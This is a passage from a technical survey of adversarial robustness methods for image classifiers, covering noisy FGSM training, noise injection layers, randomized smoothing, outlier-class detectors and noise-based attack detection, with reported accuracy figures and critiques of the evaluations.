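N-FGSM matches GradAlign's robust accuracy with a third of the compute. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes a gradient-free one, N-FGSM's accuracy was 44.4% and GradAlign's was 44.1%, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result. N-FGSM's gain over random-start FGSM is small at this perturbation budget. It was even smaller on ImageNet at 6/255, where N-FGSM reached 17.1% and random-start FGSM reached 16.5%.

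The larger difference between N-FGSM and random-start FGSM is in stability. When de Jorge and colleagues raised the perturbation limit to 12/255 in training but kept it at 8/255 in testing, the robust accuracy of random-start FGSM fell from 46.1% to zero. The robust accuracy of N-FGSM rose to 50.2%, though its clean accuracy dropped to 71.5%.

Further tests suggest that the noise itself prevents the collapse. Without noise, FGSM training had zero robust accuracy even with larger steps. With noise of ±ε, robust accuracy was 49.7% at a step of 1.25ε but zero at 1.5ε, so larger steps need more noise. The noise also reduced clean accuracy much less than attack steps of similar size did.

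De Jorge and colleagues have no proof of why N-FGSM works. They observed that after a collapse the gradients grow by several orders of magnitude and the loss surface becomes distorted, while N-FGSM keeps the gradients small and the surface smooth.

The default noise isn't always enough. With a perturbation budget of 12/255 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, N-FGSM needed noise of ±3ε, and a wider CIFAR-10 network needed ±4ε at 16/255. Longer training also caused a more gradual loss of robustness. The final network had 36.6% robust accuracy on test images, compared with 48.5% for the best network during training. Ten-step PGD training, which takes about ten times as much computation, still produced more robust networks, by a margin that grew with the perturbation budget.

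### A trainable noise layer in front of the network

Two years earlier, Schwinn and colleagues proposed nearly the same attack under the name NFGSM, with noise of ±ε and no clipping. They found it wasn't enough on its own. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, NFGSM training gave 64% robust accuracy under PGD but only 3% under the gradient-free SPSA attack, at a budget of 4/255. De Jorge and colleagues tested on other datasets, so their results don't show whether doubling the noise would fix this.

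Schwinn and colleagues instead placed a pixelwise noise injection layer in front of the network. For each pixel value x_j, the layer outputs

x′_j = x_j + n_j · exp((w_j · x_j + b_j) / 2)

where n_j is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Training adjusts w_j and b_j along with the rest of the network, so different pixels can get different amounts of noise. On MNIST, the layer learned to add less noise near the centre, where the digits are. It stays active at prediction time.

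On Fashion-MNIST, adding the layer to NFGSM training gave 67% robust accuracy under PGD and 78% under SPSA. The lower of the two scores rose from 3% to 67%, while clean accuracy fell from 85% to 82%. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score rose from 50% to 57%. Across three datasets and two one-step training methods, the layer raised the lowest score in five of six comparisons, and four of those increases were statistically significant.

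Random noise at prediction time makes a single gradient unreliable, so an attacker has to average gradients over many draws, a technique known as expectation over transformation. Schwinn and colleagues averaged over 100 draws and found that using more than ten made little difference. Their PGD attack took 50 steps, but they mention no restarts, which were part of the attack that exposed the weakness of logit squeezing.

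They also reported 59% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The two networks had different architectures, and the budget of 0.03 is slightly smaller than 8/255, so the layer may not account for the whole difference.

### Attacks on a noise-averaged classifier

Randomized smoothing turns any network f into a new classifier g that decides by majority vote over noisy copies of the input:

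g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + η) = c ), with η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived a distance within which no change to the image can alter the vote. If the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, this radius in the L2 norm is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

When σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −1.28, so the radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

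If only two classes receive votes, the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Ford and colleagues calculated the same distance for a flat boundary, with 1 − p_A as the error rate in noise. That distance was only an estimate for the base network, but the majority vote is guaranteed not to change within it, whatever the shape of the boundary.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so a program estimates a lower confidence bound on it from a sample of noisy copies. The sample size limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 copies receive the same label, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on p_A is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. A larger σ allows larger radii but makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers accuracy at small radii.

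The vote depends on how well the base network classifies noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained the network with noise augmentation. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training. Their attack looks for an image x′ within an L2 budget that maximizes

−log E_η[ F_y(x′ + η) ]

where F_y is the probability that the base network gives the correct class. An earlier attack had maximized E_η[ −log F_y(x′ + η) ], the average of the separate losses, and worked poorly.

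Taking the logarithm before or after averaging over noisy copies can change which altered image an attack selects. Suppose that one altered image gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 on two noisy copies, while another gives 0.3 on both. The first image has the higher average loss, at 2.36 compared with 1.20, because one copy has a very large loss. But the average probability of the correct class is 0.455 for the first image and 0.3 for the second. The second image therefore does more damage to the averaged classifier, and the attack of Salman and colleagues would select it.

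One training step runs as follows:

1. The program draws m noise patterns for each image.
2. It runs several attack steps on the image. At each step it averages the network's probabilities over the m noisy copies and follows the gradient of the resulting loss.
3. It adds the same m noise patterns to the finished adversarial image and trains on all m copies with the correct label.

The largest settings on CIFAR-10, eight noise patterns (m = 8) and ten attack steps, require 80 forward and backward passes per image before each weight update. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used a single noise pattern and one or two attack steps.

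They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size. No better attack can lower this figure, although sampling error gives each certificate up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| L2 radius | Noise augmentation only | Noise and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
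| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| 1.75 | 10% | 24% |
| 2.25 | 4% | 16% |

Each figure comes from the best network for that radius, so no single network achieves all the figures in a column. Salman and colleagues also had many more settings to choose from, which favours their column, but when they compared the best networks at each noise level, theirs still did better. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2.

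This is stronger evidence for combining the two kinds of training than any of the robust accuracy figures above. The comparison kept the same architectures, batch sizes and learning-rate schedules, and the result doesn't depend on the choice of test attack. How the two are combined matters, though, because ordinary adversarial training of the base network followed by smoothing gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

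The 24% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.75 also holds for an L∞ budget of 8/255, because changes within that budget have an L2 distance of at most 1.74. N-FGSM had 44.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same L∞ budget, but without a guarantee. At the smaller L∞ budget of 2/255, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images with a network whose clean accuracy was 86.2%.

The guarantee requires many runs of the network for each prediction. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy slightly in some cases. Testing such a classifier requires many noise patterns per attack step. With one pattern per step, the new attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network, and it kept improving as the number increased to about 128.

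### Noise inside the layers

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, added noise to the network's weights or to the outputs of its layers. Each value v_i becomes

ṽ_i = v_i + α_i · η, with η ~ N(0, σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the values in that layer and α_i is a coefficient that the network learns. A coefficient of 0.1 therefore means noise a tenth as large as the normal spread of the layer's values. The default version adds noise to the weights and uses one coefficient per layer.

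The noise coefficients are trained together with the weights on adversarial examples. Training on clean images alone would probably shrink the coefficients, since noise tends to raise the loss. Schwinn and colleagues discuss a similar risk for their layer, which could in principle learn to add no noise.

Rakin and colleagues report better robustness to both white-box attacks, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and black-box attacks. As with the pixelwise layer, the gradient changes between runs, so an attack that doesn't average over enough runs will overstate robust accuracy. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) re-examines the method with noise on the weights and on the layer outputs, and with coefficients set per layer, channel or element. As its title indicates, passing the usual checklist for masked gradients does not establish that a defence is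 robust.

The amount of noise is also difficult to choose. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a network trained without noise fell to random guessing when given noise with σ = 0.02 at prediction time. Training with noise restored clean accuracy. Raising σ to 0.07 then improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy again. A high level of robustness required noise in every layer, not just the internal ones.

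### Noise from a trained generator

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, wanted classifiers to tolerate ordinary image damage such as blur, snow and compression artefacts. Their adversarial noise training replaces Gaussian noise with noise from a second network, the generator:

min_θ max_φ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_{η ~ p_φ} J(θ, x + η, y)

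Training adjusts the generator's weights φ to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier's weights θ to lower it. The program scales every noise pattern to the same L2 length.

The basic generator draws noise independently for each pixel and has no access to the image. It can learn whether many small changes or a few large ones cause more errors, but it can't align the changes with the gradient for a particular image. Its noise should therefore be much weaker than an ordinary adversarial perturbation of the same length.

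Half of each training batch is clean, 30% carries noise from the current generator, and 20% carries noise from earlier versions, which keeps the classifier tolerant of older noise patterns. At regular intervals, a new generator trained from scratch replaces the current one.

The generator's noise was more harmful than Gaussian noise. For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the median length of noise needed to cause an error was 39.0 with Gaussian noise and 15.7 with the generator's. Adversarial noise training raised these medians to 136.7 and 95.4, while training on Gaussian noise raised them only to 74.8 and 31.8.

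The benefit was much smaller for other kinds of damage. Rusak and colleagues tested on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five severity levels. The last column below instead gives robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.001.

| Training | All corruptions | Corruptions other than noise | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 49.4% | 47.1% | 28.1% |
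| Adversarial noise | 51.1% | 47.7% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | 29.1% | 32.0% | 58.5% |

Corruptions other than noise are the fairer test, because the networks were trained on noise. Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on these other corruptions by 4.8 points, and the generator added only another 0.6. Both methods kept accuracy on clean images within 0.2 points of the ordinary network's.

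The budget in the last column is about a quarter of one intensity level out of 255. Even against such small changes, the noise-trained networks had less than half the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on corrupted images by about ten points and clean accuracy from 75.2% to 60.5%. Rusak and colleagues did not report training a network on both the generator's noise and ordinary attacks, so their experiments do not show whether one network could have both benefits.

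## Retraining with an extra class for adversarial inputs

The training methods described so far label every attacked image with its correct class. A developer can instead add a class for adversarial inputs, which turns the network itself into a detector. A classifier for the ten MNIST digits then has eleven outputs, and it flags an image whenever the eleventh has the highest probability. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) tested this design in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* and called the extra output an outlier class.

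### Why attacked images might form a class

Grosse and colleagues argue that adversarial images must follow a different distribution from the training set. A network is accurate on images that follow its training distribution, so it would classify adversarial images correctly if they followed it too, but it misclassifies them. Given enough examples, a statistical test should therefore be able to tell the two distributions apart.

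They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between two sets of images in the average value of any function from a chosen family. It was 0.105 between ordinary MNIST training and test images. FGSM at ε = 0.275 raised it to 0.603. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), an attack that repeatedly changes the pixel that best pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class, raised it only to 0.14. JSMA altered about 20 pixels per image on average, while FGSM alters nearly all of them.

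Harmless changes also raised the statistic. Mirroring the images brought it to 0.306 and blurring them to 1.021, well above its value for either attack. A large value therefore shows that a set of images is unusual, but not that anyone has attacked it.

A formal test based on this statistic needed 50 FGSM images or 100 JSMA images to detect an attack in all 200 trials. It also lost power when the batch included clean images, and it could not identify which images were adversarial. Grosse and colleagues added the outlier class to flag individual inputs.

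### Training the outlier class

The training has three steps:

1. The developer trains an ordinary network on clean images.
2. An attack on that network produces adversarial versions of the training images.
3. The developer trains a new network, with the extra class, on batches that are two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial. Clean images keep their labels, and all adversarial images get the outlier label.

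In the notation of the joint loss, the new network minimizes

L(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ ⅔ · J(θ, x, y) + ⅓ · J(θ, x + δ, outlier) ]

The change δ comes from attacking the original network and stays fixed while the new network trains. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues instead recomputes the attack as the network's weights change.

Unlike ordinary adversarial training, training with an outlier label also requires the network to fit a decision boundary between x and x + δ, within ε of the clean image, because it must label x correctly and flag x + δ. On MNIST, ε = 0.275 leaves plenty of room for this boundary. On CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 would leave about a ninth as much, and small harmless changes could move a clean image across the boundary.

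Noise augmentation could help with this problem by giving the network correctly labeled images that are altered but not adversarial. Without them, the network might learn to flag any unfamiliar graininess. Grosse and colleagues trained only on clean and adversarial images.

### Recovered, detected and missed

Grosse and colleagues then attacked the finished network, using full access to its weights. They sorted the attacked MNIST test images into three groups: recovered (the network gives the correct label), detected (the network chooses the outlier class) and error (neither). Each row below shows a network tested on the same type of attack it was trained on.

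| Attack | Recovered | Detected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 0.2% | 99.78% | 0.02% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 0.01% | 99.93% | 0.06% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 0% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 0.02% | 83.76% | 16.22% |

The detected column gives the true positive rate over all attacked images. Adding the recovered column gives the percentage of attacked images that were either classified correctly or flagged. The false positive rate on MNIST was about 0.5%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

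At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 incoming images came from JSMA, the network would raise about 84 correct alarms and 50 false ones.

The FGSM results overstate how well detection works. FGSM raises the loss on the correct label without targeting a particular wrong class, so on this network it may push inputs into the outlier class, where they are detected. The 84% detection rate for JSMA is more informative because Grosse and colleagues aimed that attack at the most probable wrong digit, which excluded the outlier class as a target.

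### A different attack from the one used in training

A network trained to flag FGSM images caught only 9.63% of JSMA images and misclassified the other 90.37%. A network trained on JSMA images did better on the attack it hadn't seen, flagging 96.6% of FGSM images at ε = 0.275, though at ε = 0.1 it flagged 77.16% and misclassified 20.8%. A developer who trained and tested only on FGSM would have seen almost perfect detection and missed the failure on JSMA.

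In the black-box tests, the attacker trained a substitute network on the same data, attacked it, and transferred the resulting images to the defended network. When the substitute had no outlier class, the defended network recovered 42.67% of the FGSM images at ε = 0.1 and detected 55.72%, with an error rate of 1.61%. The true positive rate was only 56%, while the correct-or-flagged rate was 98%, because many of these images had changed too little to fool the network. For JSMA, the error rate rose from 2.7% with that substitute to about 6.7% with one that copied the defence by including an outlier class.

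Grosse and colleagues call an attacker adaptive if they switch algorithms or use a substitute model. This tests the detector less severely than an attack designed to defeat it would. In a footnote, they acknowledge that later work broke their method with optimization-based attacks, which need more computation.

According to the abstract, the network either detects more than 80% of adversarial examples or forces the attacker to increase the perturbation by more than 150%. The 150% figure comes from a dataset of Android malware, where retraining did not stop JSMA but raised the average number of features it had to change from 2.3 to 5.8, out of 955. On a small medical dataset with five features, a logistic regression with an outlier class still misclassified 87.2% of attacked samples at the largest perturbation, while a neural network misclassified 0.7%. Grosse and colleagues attribute the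 difference to the limited capacity of logistic regression.

### Repeating the attack and adding noise

The outlier class learns from attacks on a network that the developer then discards. Lin, Njilla and Xiong (2022), in *Secure machine learning against adversarial samples at test time*, generate new attacks after each round of retraining and include noisy images as well:

1. Train a network on clean images and copies with Gaussian noise.
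2. Attack the current network to generate adversarial images.
3. Retrain on clean, noisy and adversarial images, using soft labels.
4. Return to step 2 with the retrained network.

*Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up involving two of the three researchers, reports that the training attacks were Carlini-Wagner and PGD. At prediction time, Lin and colleagues combine the outputs of several networks, known as an ensemble. In a separate check, they add noise to an input and see whether the answer changes.

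Generating the attacks takes much of the time, so Lin and colleagues run it in parallel with retraining. Several processors generate adversarial images from the latest available network and switch to a newer one when it is ready. As a result, some images come from an outdated version of the network. Lin and colleagues also found that the Carlini-Wagner attack could produce images faster than BIM by using a graphics processor.

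Each round of training can be short. The loss on held-out images barely fell after the third pass through the data, so Lin and colleagues suggest stopping there to prevent overfitting.

### Labels that depend on the size of the change

Dang and colleagues make their soft labels by ordinary label smoothing, with the same strength for every adversarial image. They explain that the target probabilities in Lin and colleagues' method depend on the perturbation limit.

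A hypothetical CIFAR-10 example shows what this changes. Suppose that a slightly altered picture of a cat has a target of 0.9 for "cat", and a heavily altered one has a target of 0.6. The other nine classes share the rest equally, which gives each of them about 0.011 in one case and 0.044 in the other. The usual loss, cross-entropy, multiplies each target by the negative logarithm of the network's probability for that class and adds up the results. If the network also divides its remaining probability equally, the losses are:

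| Network's probability for "cat" | Loss with target 0.9 | Loss with target 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 2.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 1.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 1.55 |

The loss is lowest when the network's probability equals the target. With an ordinary label of 1, raising the probability would always lower the loss. Here the network learns to label both pictures "cat" but to assign a lower probability to the heavily altered one.

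In a network with an outlier class, the rest of the probability could go to that class alone. The heavily altered cat would then have targets of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "outlier". The designer would have to choose a size of alteration, τ, beyond which the outlier class gets the larger share and the network should flag the image. This rule would avoid the conflict in the method of Grosse and colleagues, which gives a clean image and a barely altered copy completely different labels.

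Soft labels complicate the evaluation, however, because label smoothing with noise can raise accuracy under PGD even without training on adversarial images, sometimes by masking gradients. When retraining combines all of these techniques, any of them could produce the gain, and part of the gain could fail to reflect real robustness.

### The MNIST gains

Lin and colleagues report the following accuracy under white-box attacks. "Combined" refers to their full method.

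| Network | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 29% | 7% | 7% | 29% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98% | 49% | 98% | 42% |
| MNIST, combined | 100% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 16% | 46% | 8% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 47% | 78% | 80% | 36% |

The combined method gains between 70 and 92 points over the undefended MNIST network. Adversarial training alone is a better baseline, because comparing against it shows what the noise, soft labels and other additions contribute. Over that baseline, the combined method gains 49 points under Carlini-Wagner and 57 under DeepFool, two attacks that search for the smallest successful change. It gains only 2 points under FGSM and 1 under BIM, because adversarial training had already reached 98% against both.

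The adversarially trained network may score low because DeepFool has no fixed budget. A network can resist every change within its training budget and still misclassify an image slightly outside it, which DeepFool can reach. DeepFool's usual L2 form can also make large changes to a few pixels, which an L∞ budget forbids. Scores of 98% under BIM and 42% under DeepFool therefore don't necessarily conflict.

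The combined network's 99% accuracy is harder to interpret. An attack with no limit on the size of its change should eventually fool almost any classifier, so the size of the change it needed would be a more useful result. Near-perfect accuracy could mean that the attack reached a limit on the size of its change or the number of steps, or that it found errors with margins so thin that the ensemble or some added noise restored the correct label. In the second case, an attacker could push the image a little farther past the boundary, for instance by raising κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

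### What counts as correct

The accuracy figures give one percentage per attack and do not separate correctly labeled images from flagged ones. If flagged images count as correct, the 99% under DeepFool is the share of images either labeled correctly or flagged, and it isn't comparable with the 42% for adversarial training, which has no detector. If only correct labels count, the 99% is robust accuracy and doesn't measure how well the method detects attacks. Grosse and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting recovered and detected images separately.

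Lin and colleagues report that the network keeps an average accuracy of 99% on the standard test set. If a flag on a clean image counts as an error, false positives and wrong labels together affect about 1% of clean images. If the accuracy ignores flags, it places no limit on false positives. An accuracy of 99% is plausible only for MNIST, since the hardened CIFAR-10 network of Dang and colleagues labelled 78.65% of clean images correctly.

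An attack on a single member of the ensemble is "white-box" for that member, because the attacker has access to its weights, but it is partly a transfer attack against the full system. Lin and colleagues say they did not test adaptive attacks, so the table doesn't show what happens when an attacker targets the ensemble and the noise check together.

### Puzzles in the CIFAR-10 results

On CIFAR-10, the combined method has no obvious baseline that uses adversarial training alone. Its gains of 23 to 72 points are all relative to an undefended network, and adversarial training alone would also have produced large gains. The nearest substitute is Dang and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which reached 47.05% under FGSM at 8/255 without noisy images. Lin and colleagues' combined network reached 47% under FGSM. The two papers used different versions of the network and different software, so the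 match may be a coincidence, but it is also possible that noise and soft labels added nothing against this attack.

The 80% accuracy under BIM is suspicious for a different reason. BIM is an iterated form of FGSM, so it should normally reduce accuracy at least as much at an equal budget. It did on the undefended network, where accuracy was 8% under BIM and 16% under FGSM. After retraining, however, accuracy was higher under BIM (80%) than under FGSM (47%).

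Unequal budgets could explain the reversal. An undefended network fails under tiny changes, so BIM could beat FGSM there even with a smaller budget. Once the network tolerates small changes, the attack with the larger budget does more damage. Gradient masking could produce the same pattern if the retrained network's gradients send BIM's many small steps in poor directions, while FGSM's single large step goes past the distorted region. Running both attacks at the same series of budgets, and adding an attack that doesn't use gradients, would help distinguish these explanations.

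The undefended network's 46% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner is another sign of a weak test. That attack is normally among the strongest, yet here it left far more images correctly classified than one-step FGSM did. If it stopped too early or was allowed too small a perturbation on an ordinary network, the retrained network's 78% is not good evidence of robustness. Lin and colleagues' results under BIM and Carlini-Wagner are also high for the period. *LTD* (2021) reports 58.19% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using a soft-label form of adversarial training designed to avoid gradient masking. Those two results are about 20 points higher, though their DeepFool result is 22 points lower.

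### The follow-up on CIFAR-10

Dang and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 network on PGD images and on copies with Gaussian noise, using the simpler soft labels. They report accuracy of 65.41% under FGSM (compared with 47% for Lin and colleagues), 81% under Carlini-Wagner (compared with 78%) and 83% under DeepFool (compared with 36%). These figures measure classification accuracy rather than detection, because the network has no class for adversarial inputs.

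Much of the improvement under FGSM seems to come from the network's design. Dang and colleagues changed the first layer of ResNet-18 and removed most of the steps that shrink the image inside the network. With the official ResNet-18 and the same training, accuracy under FGSM was only 44.82%, slightly below Lin and colleagues' result.

Adding noisy images to the training set appeared to raise accuracy under FGSM from 47.05% to 65.41%. But Dang and colleagues also added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to the attacked images before classifying them, which they did not do for the network trained without noise. That noise has a standard deviation of about 25 intensity levels, three times the FGSM budget of 8 levels, and can disrupt finely tuned changes, especially the very small ones that DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner produce. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the 18-point gain came from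 training and how much from noise at test time.

Some of the reported accuracies are also higher on attacked images than on clean ones, although an attack should not make images easier to classify. The retrained network correctly labelled 78.65% of clean test images, but 81% of images attacked with Carlini-Wagner and 83% of those attacked with DeepFool. The gap was wider when Dang and colleagues spread the training across ten simulated devices, each with its own data: 66.23% on clean images and 77% under PGD. The clean and attacked figures may come from different sets of images, for example if the attacks used only images that the network had already classified correctly. In that case, the attacked figures would overstate accuracy on the full test set.

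## Adding noise at prediction time and watching for a changed answer

Adding noise at prediction time can restore the correct label of an attacked image, as may have happened in Dang and colleagues' tests. A detector can use this effect without relying on the new label. It classifies the image before and after adding random noise and flags the image if the two labels differ. Randomized smoothing also classifies noisy copies, but it takes a majority vote instead of using disagreement as a sign of an attack.

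Lin and colleagues built such a check into their system. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes an earlier detector that also uses this idea. One of its two criteria is that random changes to a natural image should not change its predicted label.

### How often the answer changes

The formula that Ford and colleagues used for errors in noise also gives the probability that noise changes the classifier's answer. If an image lies at distance d from a flat decision boundary, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ carries it across with probability Φ(−d/σ). Crossing the boundary moves a clean image out of the correct class and an attacked image back into it.

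A single noisy copy is a weak test, so a detector can try several and flag the image if any of them gets a different label. If p is the probability that the label changes for one copy, the probability that it changes for at least one of ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. The table uses σ = 0.1, and its last column shows a stricter rule that requires two changes.

| Image | One draw | Any change in ten draws | At least two changes in ten draws |
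|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 0.3 from the boundary | 0.13% | 1.3% | 0.008% |
| Attacked, 0.02 past the boundary | 42% | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| Attacked, 0.2 past the boundary | 2.3% | 21% | 2.1% |

The check works very well on attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, such as DeepFool, but it misses most attacks that go farther, as PGD often does.

More draws would catch more of these deeper attacks but would also flag many more clean images. With 100 draws and the any-change rule, the detector would flag 90% of the images 0.2 past the boundary and 13% of the clean ones. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.2 is worse, because with ten draws the detector would flag 82% of the deeper attacks and 50% of the clean images.

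If the attacker pushes the image as far past the boundary as the clean image was in front of it, the test can't distinguish the two images with any σ or number of draws. In this example, the attacker needs an L2 change of 0.6 along the shortest path, about a third of the largest L2 change that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10.

### Why the classifier needs training on noise

The false positive rate in the example is low only because the clean image lies three standard deviations from the boundary. For a clean image at a distance of 0.1, noise would change the predicted label in 16% of single draws, and the any-change rule would flag the image 82% of the time. The detector would then flag such clean images more often than the deeper attacks.

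Noise augmentation reduces these false alarms. Without it, a network in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* fell to random guessing at σ = 0.02, so even this weak noise would have changed its answer on most clean images.

Even after training the network on noise, the designer can't choose σ freely. The CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained at σ = 0.15 still mislabelled 22.5% of noisy test images. Some of those images would have been mislabelled without noise too, but many would have changed from a right answer to a wrong one, and each such change is a false alarm.

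### Measuring the fall in confidence

A noisy copy can keep its label while the network becomes much less sure of it. Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, therefore measured the change in confidence instead of waiting for a new label. If F_c(x) is the network's confidence in the class c that it predicts for image x, the relative fall after adding noise η is

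r = (F_c(x) − F_c(x + η)) / F_c(x)

A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives r = 0.33, although the label stays the same. The detector works as follows:

1. It computes r for many noisy copies of the image, 50 in the CIFAR-10 analysis.
2. It summarizes the results by 17 quantiles, from the 10% to the 90% point in steps of 5%.
3. A separate classifier, trained on clean and attacked images, turns the quantiles into a suspicion score.

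Huang and colleagues also measured how much noise augmentation contributes to detection, so their experiment is the most direct evidence for combining augmentation with a noise check. On CIFAR-10, at a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught about 77.1% of Carlini-Wagner images when the classifier had ordinary training and 98.7% when it was trained with noise augmentation. Training the classifier to tolerate noise with σ = 0.05 lowered clean accuracy by one to three points.

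They derived a limit on the size of attack that the method should catch. The clean image lies on the boundary or on its other side, so an attack of L2 length δ can move the image at most δ past the boundary. If Φ(−δ/σ) is at least 1/m, the probability that at least one of m noisy copies crosses back is at least 63%. For 50 copies and σ = 0.05, this condition holds up to δ = 0.10. In their experiments, detection stayed high up to about that length and then declined roughly linearly.

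The changes made to the Carlini-Wagner images had an average length of 0.29, well beyond this limit, yet the detector still caught nearly all of the images. The limit is for the worst case, in which the whole change lies past the boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that succeeds, so most of the change only brings the image to the boundary, and the image ends up just past it.

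Making the attack more confident tests the weakness predicted in the worked example. Huang and colleagues raised the network's average confidence in the wrong label from 0.73 to 0.97. A detector trained on BIM images caught 95% of the original Carlini-Wagner images and 83.7% of the more confident ones. The drop is moderate, and the confidence measure seems to retain some signal when the label rarely changes.

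The L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 were very small. Their budget was 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The detector caught 91.2% of BIM images at that budget, but this is weak evidence of how well it would perform at the usual one.

### Measuring the direction of the change

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) uses a third signal. When noise weakens the network's prediction on an attacked image, the true class's score tends to rise relative to the predicted class's. On a clean image, no particular class should show this relative rise.

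Let y be the predicted class and z any other class, with logits f_y and f_z. The test measures how much noise raises z relative to y:

g_z(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so Roth and colleagues took each shift, subtracted the average shift for clean images with the same pair of classes, and divided by the standard deviation of those clean-image shifts. They then averaged the results over many noisy copies and flagged the image if the average for any class z exceeded a threshold.

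Suppose the network labels an attacked image of a cat "dog", with a logit of 8 for "dog" and 5 for "cat". With noise added, the logits average 6.5 and 6. The label is still "dog", so the changed-answer rule would often miss the attack, but the gap between the logits has shrunk by 2.5. If the gap shrinks by 0.5 on average for clean images of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a reduction of 2.5 is four standard deviations above the mean.

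The measurements behind the test cast doubt on the idea that the decision boundary is flat. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the average L2 distance to the nearest boundary was 0.37 for attacked images and 0.27 for clean ones. If the boundary were flat, noise would change the labels of clean images more often, since they were closer to it on average. But when Roth and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over random directions around an attacked image, the probability of the true class rose on all sides. They called the narrow region where the attack works an adversarial cone, and random noise is likely to push an image out of it.

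Noise seems to make the true class the most likely one in some experiments but not others. Roth and colleagues found that the true class's average probability rose but never became the highest, so they looked for a subtler signal than a new label. In a later experiment on a different CIFAR-10 network, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, found a range of noise levels at which the true class was the most likely. A detector that checks for a changed answer could therefore work on one network and fail on another, even when a test of the logits works on both.

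On their best CIFAR-10 network, Roth and colleagues caught 99.1% of PGD images with a budget of 8/255, at a false positive rate of 0.2%. On five ImageNet networks, with a budget of 2/255, they caught between 99.6% and 99.9%, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. They made 256 noisy copies of each image for each type and strength of noise, and the time per image grows in proportion to the number of copies. Using one well-chosen type of noise and fewer copies was about ten times faster and caught nearly as many attacks.

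Most of these attacks were not designed to evade the detector. When Roth and colleagues designed attacks against the average loss over 100 noisy copies of each image, the detection rate on the same CIFAR-10 network fell to 71.4%, with a false positive rate of 4.5%. They concluded that even an attacker who knows the defence could not evade the test.

Hosseini and colleagues showed that such an attacker could evade the test. They first confirmed the original result, catching 96.6% of attacked images at a false positive rate of 1%. Their own attack then reduced detection to 2.2% or less, even at a false positive rate of 5%, which is worse than flagging 5% of all images at random. According to later work on attacks, cited in *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the test is based on the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

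The experiment by Hosseini and colleagues also shows that detection depends heavily on the strength of the noise. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected 38.2% of ordinary attacks with noise of σ = 0.01 and 96.6% with σ = 0.1, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

### Does adversarial training help the noise check?

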